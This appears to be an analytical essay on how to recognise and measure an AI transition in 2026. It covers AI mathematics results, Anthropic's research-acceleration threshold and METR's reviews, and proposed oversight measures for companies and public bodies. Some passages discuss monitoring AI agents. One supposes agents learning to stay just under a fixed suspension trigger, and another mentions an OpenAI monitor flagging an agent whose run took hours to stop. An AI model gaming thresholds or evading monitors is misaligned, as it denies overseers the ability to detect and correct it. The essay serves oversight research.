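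The correction can be large. Suppose someone gives a machine a 10% chance of having broad reasoning ability, is sure that any such machine would pass a certain test, and thinks that only 5% of narrower machines would. If the machine passes, the chance rises to about 69%. If they then learn that a simple trick lets 80% of narrower machines pass, the chance falls back to about 12%, and it is reasonable to stop using the test.

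A sceptic who rejects a machine's test result is making a fair correction if they can identify the trick it used to pass, but not if they object only because a machine passed or refuse to say what would convince them next time.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raises a fair doubt about when AI became able to make new discoveries. Its author had long considered new scientific or mathematical knowledge the highest bar for AI. He accepted that an internal OpenAI model cleared it in May 2026 by disproving a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. But he asked whether older models could have done the same, because if they could, the result might only show that OpenAI had searched harder. A mathematician had already got a publicly available model to reproduce the result. This doesn't settle the question, because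 an answer is easier to find once someone else has found it. But if the public model could have made the discovery unaided, the ability existed before anyone noticed it, and the date of the announcement is weak evidence of when AI acquired it.

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng has a different objection to the Riemann proof. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. She may be right about what mathematics is for, but her comparison doesn't count against the claim that AI can settle such questions, since the helicopter does reach the top.

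A company that wants to announce AGI can also lower the standard by choosing a definition that requires only the ability of a median person. It should have to justify that choice, just as a sceptic should have to justify a higher standard.

### Claims that it has already begun

Several leaders of AI companies spoke of the singularity in the summer of 2026, but they meant different things by it. The quotations and positions below come from Axios, and the interpretations are only the most natural readings of them.

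| Speaker | Claim | Probable meaning | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | AI is speeding up its own development, and the rest will follow by degrees | Research returns to its old pace although AI does more of it |
| Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity", since AI is superhuman at many things | AI beats people in many fields | Almost nothing |
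| Demis Hassabis | People stand in its "foothills" | The steep part is still ahead | Years pass without much faster progress |
| Anthropic | Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering | A forecast about one industry | People still do much of the work at some agreed date |

Musk's reason is the weakest, because computers have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades and at chess since the 1990s. Hassabis's claim is more cautious, but it has no date, so he can always say that the climb is about to begin. Altman's claim is true if AI only has to help speed up AI research, but false if AI has to improve itself without people.

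The speakers appear to be sincere. Axios reports that Hassabis is giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to focus on AGI, and that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is leaving to found a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. People don't usually make career changes like these for something they don't believe. But their sincerity is evidence only of what they expect, and all of them would benefit if investors expected it too.

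Clark made his view easier to test by giving dates. He predicts that people and an AI will together make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by April 2027, that autonomous companies will earn tens of millions of dollars by November 2027, and that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by December 2028. The forecast about companies is the easiest to check. Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery, so this one could happen on time without anyone being able to confirm it. Outsiders may also have to rely on a laboratory's claim that its AI designed a successor.

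### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a useful test case because people can usually agree on whether someone has solved a problem. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the pace of the best earlier year, when four were resolved.

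AI also did more than refute conjectures with single counterexamples. Such refutations make up about a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 78 out of 372, among the results OpenAI released on 6 October.

Even this abrupt change has several possible dates. According to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged in January 2026 that AI was at about the level of a contest problem, and his judgment was out of date by May. One could date the change to the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May, OpenAI's release in October or the Riemann proof on 20 November. But all three fall within about six months, so "mathematics changed in 2026" is true whichever one chooses.

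The change looks more gradual on a broader measure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a public list of Erdős's questions moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although some had been solved years earlier. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, has since tracked a rise in the resolved share of the list from 35.5% to 47.2%, which leaves more than half unresolved. OpenAI's 372 successes came from about 4,000 attempts, a rate of 9%. Famous problems may have been solved faster partly because companies spent more effort on them.

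Outside mathematics, the effects are much smaller so far. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that separates a signal into its frequencies, but for a billion numbers its formula implies a saving of less than one part in a billion. He expects practical uses to follow if people come to understand the ideas in the proofs. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes mixed results in physics, where an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists also need experiments to choose between theories, whereas a computer can check a proof.

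Mathematics in 2026 therefore resembles cotton in the 1790s, a small part of the whole that changed abruptly while the averages barely moved. Cotton's example also suggests that stable averages are weak evidence that the rest will stay as it is. A future historian who cares most about mathematics may well date the transition to 2026, while one who cares about wages or medicine may choose a later year.

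## Signs by which the transition could be recognised

Governments and companies have to respond to the transition while it is under way, before historians can date it. No single test would be enough, since mathematics can change completely in a year when wages barely move. They would need to measure repeatedly what groups of AI agents can do, how much AI research is automated, how the economy is growing, and whether officials can still check their own decisions.

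### What tests of single models miss

Suppose one hospital agent can only read patients' records and another can only book appointments. A tester who examined them separately would conclude that neither could move urgent patients to the front of the queue. Once somebody connects them, they can do it together without any retraining.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognise a patchwork AGI, and they propose looking for signs across the whole network of agents. The most direct sign would be groups of agents routinely solving tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general intelligence.

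A fair test of whether agents gain from working together has to give a single agent as much computing power as the group. If an agent solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will produce at least one solution 89% of the time. A group of ten that succeeds 89% of the time may therefore have gained nothing from working together, if a computer can recognise the right answer. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI got its Navier–Stokes result by running about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, during which they generated 130 billion tokens. One agent working at the same speed would have needed about a century to write as much. The result shows what a large group can do, but not whether the ability came from cooperation or from the amount of computing.

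Nobody could test every possible group of agents, because even fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs and more than two million groups of five. Tomašev and colleagues suggest following the most capable groups and recording how complex their tasks become.

Testers would also measure how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability. Suppose developers try 200 new combinations in January, and 4 of them can do something that no earlier combination could. In June they try 400, and 8 succeed. The number of successes has doubled only because developers tried more combinations, and the rate is still 2%. A rise in the rate to 5% would be more informative, because it would mean that agents had become easier to combine and that testers should expect more surprises.

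Another sign would be clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information and stay together, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores". They would look for these clusters in a map of which agents communicate with which. Finding them is harder than finding groups of friends in a social network, because agents can be copies of one another and their owners can delete and restart them. If ten agents shut down every night and identical copies replaced them every morning, a simple program would record a new cluster each day. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want each agent to have a permanent identity linked to its legal owner.

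A stable cluster of agents might just be handling a company's accounts. It would be more worrying if its problem-solving improved suddenly while it gathered resources and coordinated more closely. A company could look for this among its own agents, but looking across many companies would require somebody to collect records from all of them.

### Watching the trend

Tomašev and colleagues argue that if general ability emerges continuously, overseers should watch how fast collective abilities are growing as well as whether they have passed a threshold. Two networks might both be below the threshold, with one on course to cross it next month and the other in ten years.

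A fixed threshold also gives agents a number to stay under. If a market suspends any group that makes more than 1,000 transactions a minute, agents might learn to make 990. Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the measures and hiding the exact triggers, as financial auditors do. But outsiders can't easily check whether an overseer has followed a secret rule.

Trends are also easy to extrapolate badly. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Two measurements are consistent with very different curves. If the February share was 1% and the share rises in a straight line, it reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% in late 2027. If it follows an S-shaped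 (logistic) curve, it reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the start of February 2027. More frequent measurements would soon show which curve was closer.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

Genewein and colleagues say that tracking research automation, and whatever slows it down, is a relatively modest step that could greatly improve forecasts. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen measures. Some track how much of the research AI does, others how fast AI improves, and others whether people can still oversee the work.

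They recommend combining measures because each can mislead. One measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to staff. A company that spends 60 on chips and 40 on people has a capital share of 60%. If it raises its chip spending to 160, the share becomes 80% even though AI hasn't replaced anyone. A record of how researchers spend their time would help interpret the change, especially if they were writing less code and checking more of it.

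Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. This is broader than the verification gap, because people may be able to check something and still not do so. The gap could shrink if AI gave researchers better monitoring tools or more time for checking. It could grow if agents produced more work than people could follow, or if faster progress raised the stakes of each decision. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work.

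Staff surveys are the cheapest measure. METR (2026) considers them useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity in October with the company's most capable internal model, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The rise suggests that the newer model is more useful, but it does not show that the company's progress doubled over those months.

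Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, and to report any that an agent made anyway. They would also ask how much computing power agents can use for experiments they choose themselves. Both measures could reveal a transfer of authority to agents that tests of ability would miss.

They would also measure how quickly people respond to a warning. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Larger incidents could overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings and people reviewed 50 a week, as they do at Anthropic, they would need almost two years to review them all. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows by how much.

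### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has tried to use measurements like these as a warning. Its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

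In February 2026, before the acceleration became clear, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its models had become too good for its tests to rule out that they could do this, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company also relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

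Even if all 16 people had given the reassuring answer, that would have been weak evidence, because if 17% of a large research staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. METR found in May that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research by itself.

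Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research by August, according to the policy changes listed in its *Risk Report* (2026). It told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under double the speed. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was more than double.

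METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that pace, a company makes 1.97 years of progress in a year, only 11 days short of the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure research progress to within 11 days.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July could plausibly have crossed the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the models seemed to have crossed the threshold.

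The answer depends partly on how much of the acceleration AI caused, because only progress attributable to AI counts towards the threshold. METR's central figures (1.9 times the earlier pace, with about 80% of the increase due to AI) imply that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. But Brinsa notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the test tasks are assumed to be, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

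In an early November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold but said it had not found that any current model exceeded it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it had sometimes been slow to notice a large acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

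The policy allows this, because the threshold applies to acceleration that the company either observes or expects. The announcement is therefore a forecast and does not settle whether the July models had already crossed the threshold. Acting on a forecast is sensible if the precautions take long to prepare. But outsiders find a forecast even harder to check than a measurement, and a company could choose when to become confident in it.

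### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence that improvements in computing would make the whole economy grow explosively. His study *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* first circulated in 2015 and was published in a journal in 2021. Whether such growth happens depends on how easily people and companies can replace other things with computing.

If computing makes up 1% of an economy and grows by 50% a year while everything else grows by 2%, the whole economy grows by about 2.5%. If computing made up 10%, growth would be nearly 7%, and at 50% it would be 26%. But a sector that becomes more productive can shrink as a share of spending. Farming did, because people don't eat ten times as much when food becomes cheap. Nordhaus therefore tested whether the parts of the economy with rapidly falling prices were taking a larger share of spending.

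Other tests concern production. If machines can easily replace workers, capital should receive a growing share of income, computers and software should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity should grow faster and faster. In Nordhaus's model, wages also rise ever faster while workers' share of income falls towards zero, because each worker has more and more machines to work with. Most of the tests were negative. The shares of capital were rising as predicted, but so slowly that he put a singularity about a century or more away.

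AI now seems to pass the spending test within its own market. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year since 2023, and another that puts the factor at 13. Spending has grown despite this. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. If the price falls to a tenth and spending rises eightfold, customers are buying 80 times as much. However, some of them are paying for better models rather than more of the same, and AI is still a small part of world spending.

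The evidence on income shares is ambiguous. American workers received 53.8% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the official series began in 1947. A falling share is a sign of a singularity under Nordhaus's test, but this decline began in about 2000, long before AI could have caused it. World output is still growing by roughly 3% a year, so the economy as a whole shows no sign of a singularity.

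Economic growth would be a late sign, because even a sector that triples every year barely affects total output while it is small. Nordhaus's tests could also miss gradual disempowerment, in which growth might be high while wages fall.

### What public bodies could measure

A low count of reported AI failures is weak evidence of good administration, because the count can also be low when errors are hidden. Public bodies would have to look for errors themselves and test whether their staff still make the decisions.

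The rate at which officials overrule a system can be a misleading measure of how well they check its work. Suppose two officials each see 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a planted mistake, and each overrules the system on 50 drafts. One catches 40 of the planted mistakes, while the other chooses drafts at random and catches only two or three. Both have an overrule rate of 5%, even though the second official isn't checking the drafts. An office could instead plant mistakes regularly, remove the test cases before sending out any letters, and publish the share of planted mistakes that its officials caught.

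Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for AI companies and note that American clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results. They caution that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well the reviewers perform.

An office could also pick closed cases at random each month and ask someone to reconstruct each decision from the original documents, without seeing the system's draft. It should record whether the documents were sufficient, how long the work took and whether the person reached the same decision. The time matters because a clerk who needs much longer to reconstruct a case than to approve it can check only a few, even if every file is complete. A sample of 100 cases would be too small to detect gradual change, because even a fall from 90% to 80% in the share that someone could reconstruct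 would be only about twice its standard error.

An office could test whether it can still withdraw an AI system by switching the system off for a day and counting the cases its staff complete. It could also measure how long it takes to change a rule after a tribunal first rejects it, which took years in the Robodebt scheme. Ministries could adopt the lists of what AI systems may do that Chan and colleagues recommend for AI companies. If a ministry published its list every year, people could see a gradual transfer of authority that no single decision would reveal.

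### The latest readings

| Sign | What it tracks | Latest reading | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that only groups of agents solve | Abilities that arise between agents | About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes result | The group may simply have had more computing power |
| New abilities per new combination | How easily agents combine | No regular public figure | Developers may try only combinations that look promising |
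| Stable clusters of agents | Lasting coordination | No map covers agents from many companies | An ordinary office team may look the same |
| Share of research that AI leads | Handover of work | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | It counts tasks, whatever their importance |
| Speed of AI progress | Acceleration | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic in October 2026 | Other assumptions give 1.1 to 2.9 times |
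| Human review of agents' work | Handover of review | At most one record in a million at Anthropic | People may be reading the right ones |
| Growth of AI revenue | Demand as prices fall | About 8 times a year in early 2026 | One fast-growing company can raise the average |
| Workers' share of income | Replacement of labour by capital | 53.8% in American business in late 2025 | It was falling before modern AI |
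| Planted mistakes that officials catch | Whether officials really check | No regular public figure | Officials may guess which cases are tests |
| Decisions that a person can reconstruct | Whether an institution can correct itself | No regular public figure | The sample may leave out the hardest cases |

The best measurements come from AI companies and describe AI research. There are almost no measurements of the institutional signs, although these would be inexpensive to collect and require no access to secret models.

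### False alarms and late ones

Todd gives an example of a possible false alarm. The total revenue of the leading AI companies was growing faster every year. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the total's growth would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up.

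Watching many signs also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm every quarter, at least one will go off in 64% of quarters. Waiting until three go off in the same quarter reduces this to about 8%. These percentages hold only if the measures are independent, but several of the measures for AI research come from the same company's records, so a single mistake could set off three alarms at once.

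Waiting for stronger evidence delays an alarm. Suppose a company's models gain 6 points a year on an index, the rate doubles to 12, and each model's score could be wrong by 1.5 points. After three months the extra gain is also 1.5 points, which could easily be noise. After six months it is 3 points, twice the possible error, but by then the company may already have trained the next model.

The acceleration at Anthropic seems to have surprised researchers who study it. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a large one, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year. The unreleased models made it much less likely that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The released models alone were still consistent with that explanation.

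### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of AI progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that the company's plan to give outside evaluators ongoing access should help. METR's visit showed that such access can reveal a lot, but that little of it may reach the public. METR notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from its report had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have interpreted that evidence differently if they had seen it.

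According to Brinsa, METR also worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through. They conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz is more positive about voluntary disclosure. He was sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports at first, but now thinks they reveal a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to publish.

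Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as an industry-wide total or average. This would protect trade secrets, but an average could hide the company that matters most. If AI made research 1.2, 1.3 and 2.5 times as fast at three companies, the average would be about 1.7. A government would need to see the separate figures even if it published only the average. Researchers outside the companies can estimate some measures, such as how many research staff companies have and how they divide their computing power.

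### What thresholds are good for

A rule tied to one threshold works badly when change is gradual. If the threshold is 2, a company at 1.97 has nearly the same models and risks as one at 2.03, but the rule may impose heavy requirements on only the second. Since nobody can measure a difference that small, people will argue about whether a company has crossed the threshold instead of what it should do. The company also has a reason to choose the lower estimate, or to redefine the threshold as it gets close.

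An all-or-nothing response adds to the pressure. Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in keeping such a commitment while competitors moved ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Flexible responses suit gradual change better, but they make it easier to do too little because no particular step is clearly required.

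Thresholds still have advantages. They make a company decide in advance what it will do, when the decision is easier, and they give outsiders a promise to hold it to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists what Anthropic thinks its earlier policy achieved: the company built stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own frameworks, and lawmakers wrote the idea into the state laws SB 53 and RAISE. The policy did not produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were.

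A better rule would use the trend to decide when to start preparing for a threshold. Suppose a company must have new security in place before AI doubles its research speed, and installing it takes nine months. If research speed, measured as a multiple of its original level, is rising by 0.1 a month, the company has to begin when it reaches 1.1, because nine months later it will be at 2. If the rise quickens to 0.2 a month, starting at 1.1 leaves only four and a half months, so the company would have to slow its research or install the security sooner.
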